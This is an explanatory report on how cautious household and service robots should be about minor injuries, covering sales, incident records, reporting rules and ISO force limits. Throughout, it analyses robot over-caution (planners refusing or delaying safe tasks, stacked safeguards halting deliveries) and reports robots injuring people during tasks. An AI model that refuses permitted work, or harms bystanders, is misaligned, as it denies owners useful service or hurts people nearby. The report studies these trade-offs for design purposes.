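# Calibrating caution in household and service robots against minor physical harms

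## Household robots, small injuries and the two ways caution goes wrong

Service robots do useful work for people outside factory production. They vacuum floors, mow lawns, carry plates through restaurants and take parcels along corridors, and a few now fold towels in private homes. Unlike an industrial arm behind a fence, a service robot works around people who haven't been trained to work near it, including children and guests. Sooner or later it will bump a shin, pinch a finger or spill something hot. It could avoid nearly all of these injuries by moving at a crawl, keeping two metres from everyone and avoiding any task that involves hot liquids, but then it would hardly be worth owning. Calibrating its caution means deciding how much risk of a small injury is acceptable for the work it does, and designing it to match.

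### The robots already among people

Most service robots sold are simple household machines. *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, puts consumer sales in 2025 at almost 34.2 million, up 37% on the year before. IFR's *service robots see global growth boom* shows that floor cleaners, lawn mowers and other domestic machines were by far the largest consumer group in 2024. Businesses bought far fewer robots in 2025, almost 250,000, of which 117,500 moved goods or made deliveries. Hospitality robots came second, most of them guides, information points and telepresence machines, and professional cleaning robots came third. The 2026 release has no separate figure for robots that carry trays in restaurants.

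These numbers come from a sample of 238 suppliers, and IFR strongly discourages comparing different years' editions. For example, growth of 37% to 34.2 million implies sales of about 25 million in 2024, but the previous edition gave close to 20 million for that year.

Humanoids, robots with a roughly human shape, are still rare, and few are in homes. About 7,000 full-size ones (taller than 140 cm) were sold in 2025, the first year the federation's yearbook counted them, according to idw's *World Robotics Service Robots 2026* (2026). *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) cites a projection of around 82,000 humanoids for 2026, though that count may not use the same height limit. The Norwegian-American company 1X is taking orders for a home humanoid, NEO, at $20,000 or $499 a month. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, expected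 it in American homes at the end of 2026, with human operators at first steering it for part of its work. The Californian company Figure sent its humanoids into 30 unfamiliar homes to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. They finished the whole task in 56% of trials, according to Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026).

A humanoid robot can cause more kinds of small injury than a robot vacuum can. Both can trip someone, but a humanoid working in a kitchen could also pinch someone with its fingers or scald them with water from a kettle it is carrying.

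### Injury, hazard and risk

A minor injury is a harm that heals fully with first aid at most, such as a bruise, a small cut, a pinched finger or a superficial scald. Trauma researchers use the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which grades single injuries from 1 (minor) to 6 (beyond current treatment), chiefly by their threat to life. Grade 1 covers all four examples, but it also includes some injuries that need a doctor, such as a simple broken finger, so a robot maker's promise of "nothing above grade 1" would allow worse injuries than most customers would assume.

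Suppose someone on a sofa says to a home robot, "Bring me my tea." The tea is a hazard, meaning an object, state or motion that could cause harm. The probability is the chance that tea reaches somebody's skin on this trip, and the severity is how bad the burn would be if it did. Risk combines the two. A precaution is a change to how the robot does the task, and it usually reduces only one of them. A lid lowers the probability of a scald, while letting the tea stand for a few minutes lowers the severity. Taking the route behind the sofa also lowers the probability, but it may add a new hazard if there is a toy on the floor there.

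The same hazard can also cause injuries of very different severity. A splash of hot drink that leaves a red patch on an adult's forearm could put a toddler in hospital. So "minor" describes an outcome rather than a hazard, and a designer cannot assume that hot drinks will cause only minor injuries.

### Four places to set the caution

The request for tea passes through four parts of the robot, and a designer can make each of them more or less careful.

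It arrives first at the planner, now usually a vision-language model, which turns a request into steps. In Google DeepMind's current system, Gemini Robotics ER 2 reasons about the room and plans, while a second model, Gemini Robotics 2, turns images and words into motor commands (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, 2026). For the tea, the planner decides which mug to use, whether to fit a lid, which route to take, and whether to hand the mug to the person or put it on the side table. It can also ask a question first. However, the planner can miss hazards that its cameras don't show. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a hot glass may look almost identical to a cold one, so a robot with ordinary cameras can have enough information to hand over a glass but not enough to do it safely.

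Some designs put a guardrail, a separate check on the proposed action, just after the planner. *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (2026) describes one for home robots that applies rules to a map of rooms and objects, with each object's type, position and properties. The rules need no training, and a team can tune them on a small set of test cases, which is about the most direct way to adjust a robot's caution. But a rule about hot liquids can only trigger if the map records that the tea is hot.

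The policy comes next. It is the trained function that turns what the robot senses into movements, and it controls how tightly the fingers grip the mug, how level the mug stays and how fast the hand moves towards the person. It learns caution in training from the examples it imitates and the penalties it receives, so a team that finds it too cautious or too rough generally has to retrain it or correct its output at a later stage. Good sensing also helps. NEO's hands have touch sensors and force control, although Vargas (2026) cautions in *Home robots can already walk* that the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

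Motion control then turns the policy's output into motor commands, and can cap speed, hold a distance or stop the arm, often without understanding the task. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) bases its design on this observation: choosing which object to approach may take vision and language, but local distance readings are enough to work out whether the next step forward would cause a collision. A part that handles only a few well-defined numbers can be small enough to verify, unlike a large vision-language model.

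Distance readings, however, don't show whether a robot is carrying hot tea. Tsai and colleagues describe an experiment by Hynninen and Kyrki in which a fixed robot arm carrying water made an emergency stop in 0.73 seconds, and the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the controller took the movement of the liquid into account, the stop took 0.87 seconds and the tilt fell to 5.3 degrees. The robot can take the extra 0.14 seconds only if it starts braking early enough. An engineer who shortens the stopping time as a precaution may reduce the risk of a bump but increase the risk of a scald.

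The last place is the hardware, meaning the robot's weight, padding, and compliant joints, which give way when pushed. It matters most when everything above it has failed. NEO weighs about 30 kg and has a soft polymer body under a washable cover, according to the maker's figures in Mchunu's *1X NEO Review (2026)*. At its listed walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, it carries about 29 joules of kinetic energy (half the mass times the speed squared). At its claimed top running speed of 6.2 metres per second, it would carry nearly 580. A light robot is therefore gentle only while its motion controller keeps it slow. Contact limits set how hard a robot may press on a person, and they differ between parts of the body, such as the hand and the face. Padding does not make spilled tea any less hot.

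### Under-caution and over-caution

A robot is under-cautious when it goes ahead without a safeguard that the situation required, and over-cautious when it restricts, delays or refuses a task that could safely go ahead. Both terms describe the robot's choice, not the outcome. A robot that carries a brim-full open mug past a crawling baby is under-cautious even if it spills nothing.

Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, a test of how planners respond to risky scenes, define the two errors as conditional probabilities. In slightly simplified form:

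- under-caution rate = P(robot simply proceeds, given that the situation required a safeguard)
- over-caution rate = P(robot does anything else, given that simply proceeding was safe)

The under-caution and over-caution rates have different denominators, so a team has to report both. For example, a robot that refuses every request has an under-caution rate of 0% and an over-caution rate of 100%.

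A robot that leaves a task unfinished is not necessarily being too cautious. Tsai and colleagues use the term "safe non-completion" for a robot that cannot deliver the drink but sets it down away from people or asks for help. They want evaluators to separate this from unnecessary refusal, where the robot could have done the job. They also note that refusing does not protect people once the robot is already holding the mug.

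Suppose a robot's planner gives every situation a danger score and adds a precaution whenever the score passes a threshold. The scores are noisy because cameras miss things and models make errors. Suppose also that the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for safe situations and on 2 for hazardous ones. The two curves overlap, so no threshold separates them cleanly, and lowering it to prevent more injuries also adds more needless precautions. The table gives the results for this robot and for one whose better perception raises the hazardous average to 3.

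| Average score of hazardous situations | Threshold | Under-caution | Over-caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 2% |
| 2 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 0 | 2% | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 2% | 16% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 7% | 7% |

With the first robot, lowering the threshold from 1 to 0 removes most of the under-caution but causes needless interference in half of all safe tasks. The second robot reaches the same 2% rate of under-caution while interfering in only 16% of safe tasks. A heat sensor that tells a hot mug from a cold one provides this kind of improvement. These numbers are invented, but real planners show the same pattern. Cui and colleagues found that a low rate of one error usually came with a high rate of the other. A small model they trained on safety examples kept both rates fairly low on single images, but became badly over-cautious on longer sequences. Prompting can also act like a shift in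 threshold. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that on IS-Bench, a set of 161 simulated household scenarios, prompting agents to reason step by step about safety made them safer but less likely to finish the task.

Softer hardware also helps, by reducing the number of situations that need a safeguard rather than by changing the scores. If a padded, yielding arm cannot bruise anyone at walking pace, the robot no longer needs to come to a full stop to avoid brushing against someone in a narrow hallway. The team then has to move the threshold. If it pads the arm but keeps the old settings, injuries fall, and the hallway stops that used to be justified become over-caution.

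Stacking safeguards reduces the number of hazards a robot misses but increases the number of safe actions it delays. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its own layers to slices of Swiss cheese: each has holes, but together they stop most accidents. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of hazards and delay 5% of safe deliveries. If their errors are independent, only one hazard in a thousand gets past all three, but about 14% of safe deliveries are delayed. Independence is doubtful, though, and the one-in-a-thousand figure depends on it most. As Tsai and colleagues warn, a planner, a monitor and a controller can each work as designed and still all rely on the same out-of-date view of the room, in which case three layers protect little better than one.

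### Small rates, many movements

Rachman and colleagues call a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time a technical feat, but if it makes 10,000 movements a day, 100 of them will be mistakes.

Most of those mistakes hurt nobody. The robot misses an object it reaches for, folds a towel crookedly or brings the wrong mug. Figure's robots failed to finish 44% of their trials, but the chores were making beds, folding towels and tidying living rooms, where failure mostly leaves a room untidy. An error can injure someone only if a person is within reach and the contact is hard, sharp or hot enough to do damage.

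Even rare injuries add up when robots make many errors. Suppose, for illustration, that one error in a thousand leaves a bruise or a scald. A robot making 100 errors a day would then injure somebody about every ten days, which few households would put up with. A fleet of 7,000 such robots, roughly one year's sales of full-size humanoids, would cause 700 minor injuries a day. Excessive caution adds up too. A robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and halts needlessly on 1% of them halts 100 times a day, and its owner may well switch the safeguard off.

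## Which small injuries happen and how often

Few real figures exist for how often service robots hurt people. *Failing Gracefully* (2026), a paper on limiting the damage when a service robot fails, describes the shortage of data from real deployments as a major bottleneck and offers a simulated benchmark instead. The public record consists of scattered news stories, lawsuits and accident registers, mostly about injuries serious enough to need a doctor or unusual enough to be filmed. A design team can use these sources to learn how robots hurt people, but can learn little from them about how often it happens.

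### What has gone wrong so far

Robot vacuums are the most common service robots, but there are few public reports of them hurting anyone. *Fire Department Rescues Woman Attacked by Robot Vacuum* (Crowe, 2015) describes one well-known case, in which a vacuum caught the hair of a South Korean woman lying on her floor and the fire department had to free her. Trips don't make the news, but they are probably far more common, since the machine is low and moves across the floor while people are walking around.

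Japan has good figures for a different vacuum hazard, battery fires. The Consumer Affairs Agency's notice *消費生活用製品の重大製品事故に係る公表について* (消費者庁, 2025) lists 24 fires and no injuries among 11,725 recalled Eufy vacuums and replacement batteries, or about one fire for every 490 units. The fire rate doesn't apply to robot vacuums in general, because the importer recalled this line over its batteries. The lack of listed injuries also doesn't show that minor ones are rare. The importer would have no duty to report bruises even if each machine tripped somebody once in ten years, which would add up to over 1,000 trips a year.

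The obvious hazard of a robot mower is its blades, and some of the best evidence on what they do comes from tests on dead hedgehogs. *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level* describes tests of 18 mowers on hedgehogs of four weight classes, in three positions. The damage depended on the model, and in some runs the mower failed to detect a juvenile. Pivoting blades fold into a protective frame when they hit something harder than grass, while fixed blades stay exposed. A toddler's foot is also small and close to the ground, but the tests cannot show how often a mower would encounter one. The injury would not necessarily be minor. *Pediatric lawn mower-related injuries and contributing factors for bystander injuries* (Jennissen, Krupp and colleagues, 2023), a study of children hurt by lawn mowers, includes amputation among its subjects.

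Injury data are most lacking for serving robots. They carry soup and coffee between tables, so collisions and scalds must happen sometimes, but accident studies rarely separate these robots from other machines. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* covers 369 robot accidents in Korea from 2009 to 2019, of which 355 happened in manufacturing and only 14 in service and construction combined. The study counts injured operators, so it would not include a diner scalded by spilled soup.

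Sidewalk delivery robots have more reported injuries, perhaps because they work in public among strangers, who have good reason to complain. In autumn 2023, a Starship robot crossed in front of Trudy Perez, a 73-year-old parking attendant at Arizona State University. It reversed as she walked behind it and knocked her down, according to the lawsuit described in KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026). The police officer at the scene noted a cut on her arm, which would have been graded as a minor injury that day, but the lawsuit says doctors later found a spinal fracture.

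OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Injuries and Disruption in Los Angeles* (2026), a summary written by AI from press reports, includes a cyclist with a head injury and a broken collarbone. Cortright's *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (2026) reports that a cyclist in New Jersey says a delivery robot struck him and that he plans to sue. A robot can also endanger wheelchair users while standing still. In 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student in Pittsburgh, described how a Starship robot stopped on the curb ramp she needed, leaving her in the road in her wheelchair as the traffic light changed.

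In the incident with the most injuries, the robot never touched the people who were hurt, so softer bumpers would not have protected them. On 26 October 2026 a Starship robot entered a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn against a red light. A bus driver braked sharply, the bus hit the robot, and standing passengers fell. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, reports that the transport company put the number of injured at up to nine. Starship said the robot misread the light because of night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the signals.

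In 2026, humanoid robots were reported to have hit children at two public shows. On 1 June, a Unitree G1, which weighs over 30 kg, kicked a boy in the stomach during a programmed kung-fu routine at a Children's Day event in Urumqi, China. The organisers said that the boy was not seriously injured and did not need hospital treatment (Kowal, 2026, *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu*). In a video that spread in March, another humanoid hit a child in the face while dancing, also without serious injury. Engineers said that the robot in Urumqi was functioning "as intended" (Prada, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*). They may well be right, because a robot that plays back a fixed routine can kick a child who steps into range without malfunctioning. A maker who looks only for malfunctions will therefore miss this kind of injury.

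Falls caused much of the harm in these cases, so whether a person falls matters more than how hard the robot hits them. Perez and the bus passengers were hurt when they hit the ground or the floor of the bus, and the cyclist probably broke a collarbone the same way.

### Who has to report an injury

Most reporting systems have a threshold, and a bruise or a small cut usually falls below it.

| System | Who reports | What triggers a report | Small injuries it misses |
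|---|---|---|---|
| NEISS, the US emergency-room sample | A sample of hospitals | An emergency visit involving a consumer product | Injuries that people treat at home or take to a family doctor or urgent care |
| US severe-injury reports | Employers | A hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye | Nearly all, including any to customers or passers-by |
| Ohio workers' compensation | Workers and employers | A claim for a work injury | Those that nobody claims for, and any to the public |
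| US duty on companies that sell consumer products | Makers, importers, distributors and retailers | A defect that could be a substantial hazard, or an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death | Single small injuries that don't point to such a risk |
| EU duty on makers of consumer products | Mainly manufacturers | An accident that causes death or serious harm to health | Those that heal with first aid |
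| Japan's serious-accident reports | Makers and importers | Death, 30 or more days' treatment, carbon monoxide poisoning or fire | All, unless there is also a fire |
| Korea's Consumer Injury Surveillance System | Hospitals, fire services and consumers | Treatment, a call-out or a complaint | Those that people treat themselves and don't complain about |
| Press-based registers | Editors | News coverage or an official document | Those that nobody films, reports or sues over |

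In the US, section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act gives a company 24 hours to report once it has the relevant information. In the EU, the General Product Safety Regulation, which applies to products sold since December 2024, requires a manufacturer to report a serious accident without undue delay. Neither law requires a company to count bumps. An American manufacturer with 500 complaints of pinched fingers may well have to report them, since so many could reveal a dangerous defect, but it doesn't have to report a single pinched finger.

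Japan's 30-day threshold appears in guidance from the Consumer Affairs Agency, 消費者庁 (2020). Even accidents above it can take a long time to reach the authorities. The September 2025 notice covers 13 accidents, and in five of them the agency reprimanded the company for missing the reporting deadline. One was a bicycle accident from more than two years earlier. Japan's product-safety institute, NITE, also investigates less serious accidents that companies, consumer centres, fire services and police report to it, according to its *2024年度 事故情報収集報告書*. Some small injuries should reach the institute this way, but only if somebody complains first.

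Korea's system can produce the kind of count robot makers need. The Asia Business Daily's *Almost a Disaster While Viewing Cherry Blossoms* used it to report 1,206 stroller accidents over five years, 287 of them in the last year. A similar search for robot vacuums would be an easy place to start.

NEISS would be unreliable for rare injuries even if everyone who had one went to hospital, because it covers only a sample of emergency departments. Statisticians scale up the sampled cases to estimate the national total. For example, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *NEISS Data Highlights* reports an estimate of 34,538 martial-arts injuries for 2024, based on 891 actual cases, or about 39 injuries per case. At that ratio, if robot vacuums sent 400 Americans to emergency rooms in a year, the sample would include around ten of them, too few for a reliable estimate. Those cases could be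 identified only if the hospital's notes mentioned that the vacuum was a robot.

The press-based registers can be more specific about the robot, but their contents depend on what journalists choose to report. AI Incident Database's *Sidewalk users* includes a delivery robot that shattered a glass bus shelter in Chicago after all three of its sensor systems missed the glass. A bruised shin on the same street would be unlikely to get an entry. The Machine Record requires either two independent news outlets or one document from a regulator or court, as its entry *Employee Is Struck By AGV And Sustains Broken Leg* explains. It also groups several stories into one case. A count of headlines would include the Tallinn accident several times, since outlets were still running the story in November, including Wilkins (2026), *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*.

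Two American workplace studies suggest how many injuries are missed when only severe ones are counted. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) uses the severe-injury reports and identifies 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022, about ten a year. Mobile robots caused 23 of these accidents, which resulted in 27 injuries, mainly broken legs and feet. *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) uses insurance claims instead and identifies 1,076 that involved robots, about 54 a year in a single state. In 85% of these claims, the worker needed only medical care and missed no more than a week of work.

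The Ohio insurer covers about two-thirds of the state's workers, a little over 2% of the American workforce. At the same rate, its 54 claims a year would be more than 2,000 nationwide, or roughly 200 for each severe-injury report. The true ratio is probably lower, because Ohio has more factories than most states, the federal reports leave out states that run their own safety programmes, and a fifth of the Ohio claims were for strains and other overexertion rather than contact with a robot. Three-quarters of the claims also involved robot arms that share a workspace with people, so the ratio is only a loose guide to homes and restaurants. Even so, the severe-injury reports clearly miss the great majority of injuries, and both datasets usually miss those that a worker covers with a plaster before carrying on.

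### The same injuries without robots

People trip, scald themselves and trap their fingers all the time without any help from a robot. American emergency departments treated about 3.1 million injuries involving stairs, ramps, landings and floors in 2024, according to the National Safety Council's *Consumer Product Injuries*. Children under five and adults of 65 or over had the highest rates. Spread across about 336 million people and every hour of the year, day and night, this gives:

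3,101,789 injuries ÷ (336 million people × 8,760 hours) ≈ 1 injury per million person-hours

The figure includes injuries involving both dry and wet floors, whether or not the floor caused them. There is no comparable figure for wet floors alone. Wet floors matter here because a mopping robot may leave a floor wet when nobody expects it.

Algaze and colleagues (2012) estimated from the same hospital sample that American emergency departments treated about 140,000 children a year for door injuries between 1999 and 2008. More than half of these injuries were pinches. The Child Accident Prevention Trust, a British charity, has estimated that about 30 babies and toddlers a day go to hospital in the UK with burns from hot drinks. These figures are useful mainly for ranking hazards. A robot that carries tea or closes doors takes over tasks that already injure many small children.

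All the hospital figures understate small injuries, by an amount that changes with people's habits. The National Safety Council notes that in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, emergency visits for relatively minor injuries such as sprains fell by over 40%, while those for amputations stayed fairly stable. Some of the fall was real, because people played less sport, but many people with a sprained wrist probably stayed at home. Emergency-room data are therefore much more reliable for amputations than for bruises.

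The comparison should also include whatever the robot replaces. In GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*, Ali Kashani, who runs the delivery company Serve Robotics, argues that each robot delivery means one fewer car trip. If that is right, a robot that occasionally bruises a shin could still make a street safer, because cars can kill. But some city couriers ride bicycles, and replacing a bicycle delivery doesn't remove a car trip, so the argument depends on the mix of trips in each neighbourhood.

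### A rate for Chicago's delivery robots

Calculating an injury rate requires a count of injuries and the number of hours in which they could have happened. Chicago has most of this information for delivery robots. Coco and Serve run about 100 of them there, according to the GRASP Lab article. CBS News found that the companies' permits require them to report injuries, and two city offices review monthly reports from both companies, according to WBEZ. But the residents who want the robots paused are still asking the city to release its safety data.

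The residents' petition provides a rough substitute. By 8 December 2025, people had submitted over 350 incident reports through it, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025). The calculation below starts from that number and uses assumptions where data are missing.

1. **Injuries.** The reports include blocked sidewalks and collisions as well as injuries. Suppose one in ten describes an injury, which makes 35.
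2. **Robots in use.** Coco started in December 2024. Suppose its fleet grew steadily to 50 over the year, an average of 25 robots for 365 days, or 9,125 robot-days. Serve launched 50 robots in September 2025. If they started in the middle of the month, they add 84 days each, or 4,200 robot-days. The total is about 13,300.
3. **Hours of use.** Suppose each robot spends eight hours a day on the street. That gives about 107,000 robot-hours.
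4. **Rate.** 35 injuries ÷ 0.107 million hours ≈ 330 injuries per million robot-hours.

This would mean roughly one injury per robot per year. The next table shows how far other plausible assumptions move the result.

| Assumptions | Injuries | Robot-hours | Injuries per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 35 | 107,000 | 330 |
| Only 2% of reports describe an injury | 7 | 107,000 | 66 |
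| The petition caught one injury in five | 175 | 107,000 | 1,600 |
| Coco had 50 robots from the start, and all robots worked 12 hours a day | 35 | 269,000 | 130 |
| All robots worked 4 hours a day | 35 | 53,000 | 660 |
| Lowest combination | 7 | 269,000 | 26 |
| Highest combination | 175 | 53,000 | 3,300 |

The highest result is more than 120 times the lowest. Most of that range comes from the injury count, which varies by a factor of 25, while the hours vary by a factor of five. It's unclear whether the count is too high or too low. The reports come from people who responded to a campaign against the robots, and nobody seems to have checked them, so some may be exaggerated. But most people with a bruised shin will never have heard of the petition, so the count may also miss many injuries.

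The rate of 330 injuries per million hours for delivery robots is not directly comparable with the rate of one per million for stairs and floors. The floor figure includes only injuries that reached an emergency room, and it counts hours of a person's life, while an hour of a robot's time on a busy sidewalk involves many people. If a robot passes 200 people in an hour, 330 injuries per million hours is fewer than two per million encounters. The injuries may also be mild, since both companies told CBS News that their robots go no faster than 5 miles per hour and slow down near pedestrians.

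Coco and Serve could replace most of these assumptions with data, since they have to report injuries and their fleet records should show how many hours each robot drove. Until they or the city publish those numbers, an assessor should be suspicious of any claim about delivery robots' injury rate, whether from a company or a petition. A trial without injuries wouldn't establish the rate either, because even at the middle rate of 330, a robot would most likely drive 1,000 hours without injuring anyone.

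### Which harms to design against first

The Japanese institute NITE assesses products with R-Map, a method that combines how often an accident happens with how much harm it does. For most service robots the frequency is unknown, but a team can still rank the harms by how severe they can get, how many people the robot exposes to them and how much the remedy costs, even before it puts a monetary value on minor injuries.

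Falls should come first because they are the most common household injury in the emergency-room data, they harm older people most, and, as in the Perez case, what looks like a cut can turn out to be a broken spine. Nearly every kind of robot can cause one, from a vacuum at the top of the stairs to a delivery robot that reverses without checking behind it, and a padded shell helps little when a person falls over the robot.

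Hot liquids come next, mainly because of the risk to small children. Few reports link robots to scalds so far, but few robots have carried hot drinks in homes with toddlers, so the small number of reports doesn't show that the risk is low. Teams building serving robots or kitchen humanoids should treat scalds as a main hazard from the start.

Blades and rotating brushes may rarely injure anyone, but they also deserve early attention because the remedies are simple. A mower can have pivoting blades, and a brush motor can cut out when hair jams it. Light bumps at walking pace are probably the most frequent injuries and the least harmful, so they can wait, provided they don't knock anyone over.

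Most of the injury rates needed to test this ranking are missing, including those for trips over robot vacuums, cuts from robot mowers, scalds from serving robots and fingers pinched by humanoids. For vacuums, operating hours should be easy to get, since many models log every cleaning run. The manufacturer would then only have to ask a few thousand owners whether anyone in the house had tripped over the vacuum in the past year, and whether it hurt.

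## How hard a robot may touch a person

The most detailed limits on how hard a robot may touch a person were written for factories. In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work next to people without a fence, which limits the force and pressure on each part of the body. In 2025 ISO moved these limits unchanged into its revised standard for industrial robot systems, ISO 10218-2 (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026, *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*). Neither document covers robots in homes, but a design team has few other numbers to start from.

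The 2025 revision also changed "collaborative" from a description of a robot to a description of how it is used, so an assessor can now approve only a particular use. The same change makes sense in a kitchen, where an arm may be harmless holding a towel but dangerous holding a bread knife.

### Limits for the hand, chest and face

Most body parts have two force limits, one for brief contact, as when a robot knocks a free hand aside, and a lower one for sustained contact, as when it traps the hand against a table. Tissue tolerates more force in a short knock, so the limit doubles for contact of under half a second, except on the skull, forehead and face. The chest and face values below come from *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023), and the hand values from Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*.

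| Body part | Limit when trapped | Limit for a brief impact | Stiffness | Effective mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 140 N | 280 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg |
| Face | 65 N | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg |

A newton (N) is roughly the weight of 100 grams, so 140 newtons on the chest is like a 14 kg weight resting there. The stiffness figure means a push of 25 newtons dents the chest by about a millimetre. Effective mass is how much of the body's mass has to move when the robot hits it. A free hand counts as only 0.6 kg because it swings away at the wrist, while a thigh counts as 75 kg because a standing person can't pull the leg back in time.

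A force limit alone would let a robot press on someone with 140 newtons through the head of a screw, so there are pressure limits as well. Spread over 10 square centimetres, 140 newtons is a pressure of 14 newtons per square centimetre. Over one square centimetre, it is 140. The force limit usually matters more for a robot's broad, rounded forearm, and the pressure limit for the edge of its gripper. A team has to check both limits, including for whatever the robot is holding.

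The specification rules out sharp contact altogether. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) puts the boundary at a contact area of about half a square centimetre. The contact area of a fork or the corner of a picture frame is well below that, so the limits include no safe force for poking someone with either.

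### From a force limit to a speed limit

A robot's designers have to work out in advance how fast it may be moving when it hits someone, because the arm has very little time to sense the contact and brake before the force peaks. Han, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, hit volunteers with a pendulum and found that the force peaked, on average, 29 to 41 milliseconds after first contact.

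The calculation treats the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them. The spring stands for the tissue.

1. A robot of effective mass m₁, moving at speed v, hits a body part of effective mass m₂ that is standing still.
2. The robot slows down and the body part speeds up until both move at the same speed, which by conservation of momentum is m₁v/(m₁ + m₂). At that moment the tissue is at its most compressed and the force is at its highest.
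3. By then the two masses together have lost kinetic energy of ½μv², where μ = m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂) is their combined effective mass. It is always smaller than either mass alone.
4. The compressed tissue holds this energy. A spring of stiffness k under force F stores F²/2k.
5. Setting F²/2k equal to ½μv² gives the highest permitted speed:

v = F/√(μk)

Here F is the force limit. It makes no difference whether the robot bounces off afterwards, since the peak force has already passed.

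ISO's rule of thumb for the robot's effective mass is half the mass of its moving parts plus the load it carries. Suppose a light arm has 6 kg of moving parts and carries 1 kg, which makes 4 kg. A heavy arm has 38 kg of moving parts and carries 5 kg, which makes 24 kg. For a brief impact on a chest that is free to move back:

- light arm: μ = (4 × 40)/(4 + 40) = 3.64 kg, so v = 280/√(3.64 × 25,000) = 0.93 metres per second
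- heavy arm: μ = (24 × 40)/(24 + 40) = 15 kg, so v = 280/√(15 × 25,000) = 0.46 metres per second

The light arm has a sixth of the mass and may move twice as fast. The next table extends the calculation to the hand and face, and to people who cannot move back, such as someone standing against a wall. When a person cannot move back, the body part behaves as if it were infinitely heavy, so μ equals the robot's effective mass, and the lower force limit applies.

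| What the robot hits | Light arm (4 kg) | Heavy arm (24 kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Chest, free | 0.93 m/s | 0.46 m/s |
| Chest, trapped | 0.44 m/s | 0.18 m/s |
| Hand, free | 1.42 m/s | 1.34 m/s |
| Hand, trapped | 0.26 m/s | 0.10 m/s |
| Face, free | 0.16 m/s | 0.12 m/s |
| Face, trapped | 0.12 m/s | 0.05 m/s |

Making a robot's arm lighter helps most when the person is trapped. It helps hardly at all when the arm hits a hand that is free to move, because the hand is so light that even a heavy arm pushes it aside.

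Padding helps by lowering the combined stiffness. A pad as stiff as the chest would halve it and allow about 1.4 times the speed, as long as the impact doesn't flatten the pad. But padding can't compensate for a robot that is both heavy and fast. If the 30 kg humanoid NEO walked into someone's chest at 1.4 metres per second as a single rigid block, which is the worst case, the formula gives a force of about 920 newtons, more than three times the limit of 280 newtons. Padding would have to compress by about 11 cm to bring the force down to that limit. A humanoid of this weight has to slow to about 0.4 metres per second before it touches anyone, or keep its distance. It has to go slower still if the person is walking towards it, because v is the speed at which the two approach each other.

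A robot's permitted speed depends even more on what it can perceive than on its weight. Zanella and colleagues calculated limits for a Franka Emika Panda, a research arm with an effective mass of about 5.5 kg under ISO's rule. Its true effective mass changes with its pose and direction of movement. An arm that accounts for this, and can tell that it could only hit a chest that is free to move, may travel at 1.55 metres per second on average. If the arm can't tell which part of the body it might hit, or whether the person is trapped, it has to assume every time that it could hit a trapped face. Its limit is then only 0.10 metres per second, so it needs ten seconds to reach across a metre of table. This lack of information probably causes much of the over-caution in robot arms.

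### Where the formula goes wrong

Kirschner and colleagues tested the formula on four commercial arms by driving them into a force-measuring device. They also found that the specification contradicts itself, sometimes defining brief contact by how long the force lasts and sometimes by whether the body part can move away. Suppose a robot pins a hand to a worktop, senses the contact and springs back after a fifth of a second. The contact is brief by the first definition but not by the second, because the hand couldn't move. The formula lets one of the arms, a Universal Robots UR10e, travel at 1.25 metres per second if an assessor treats the hand as free, but at only 0.28 metres per second if the assessor treats it as immovable.

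The researchers didn't test the higher speeds on the simulated hand because they expected forces above the device's 500-newton limit. At the lower speeds, which should have produced 280 newtons, the four arms produced between 228 and 427 newtons, depending on where in its reach each arm made contact. A better estimate of effective mass, available only for the Franka arm, permitted a higher speed, which produced 413 newtons in one position.

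For a person's back, the formula was mostly too cautious. At the lower speeds, the arms produced between 147 and 311 newtons, although 420 would have been acceptable. A team that relies on the formula alone could therefore make the same robot too cautious around backs and not cautious enough around hands.

Measuring the forces avoids this but takes time. Kirschner and colleagues needed nearly an hour to find a safe speed for one contact point and one body part, and estimated more than five hours for three points and two body parts. They consider this uneconomical for a factory that often rearranges its robots. But a company selling thousands of identical home robots can measure the forces once, in many poses and at many speeds, and store the results in every robot. The measurements would also have to cover different loads, since a robot carrying a full saucepan hits harder than one carrying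 a napkin.

### What volunteers felt

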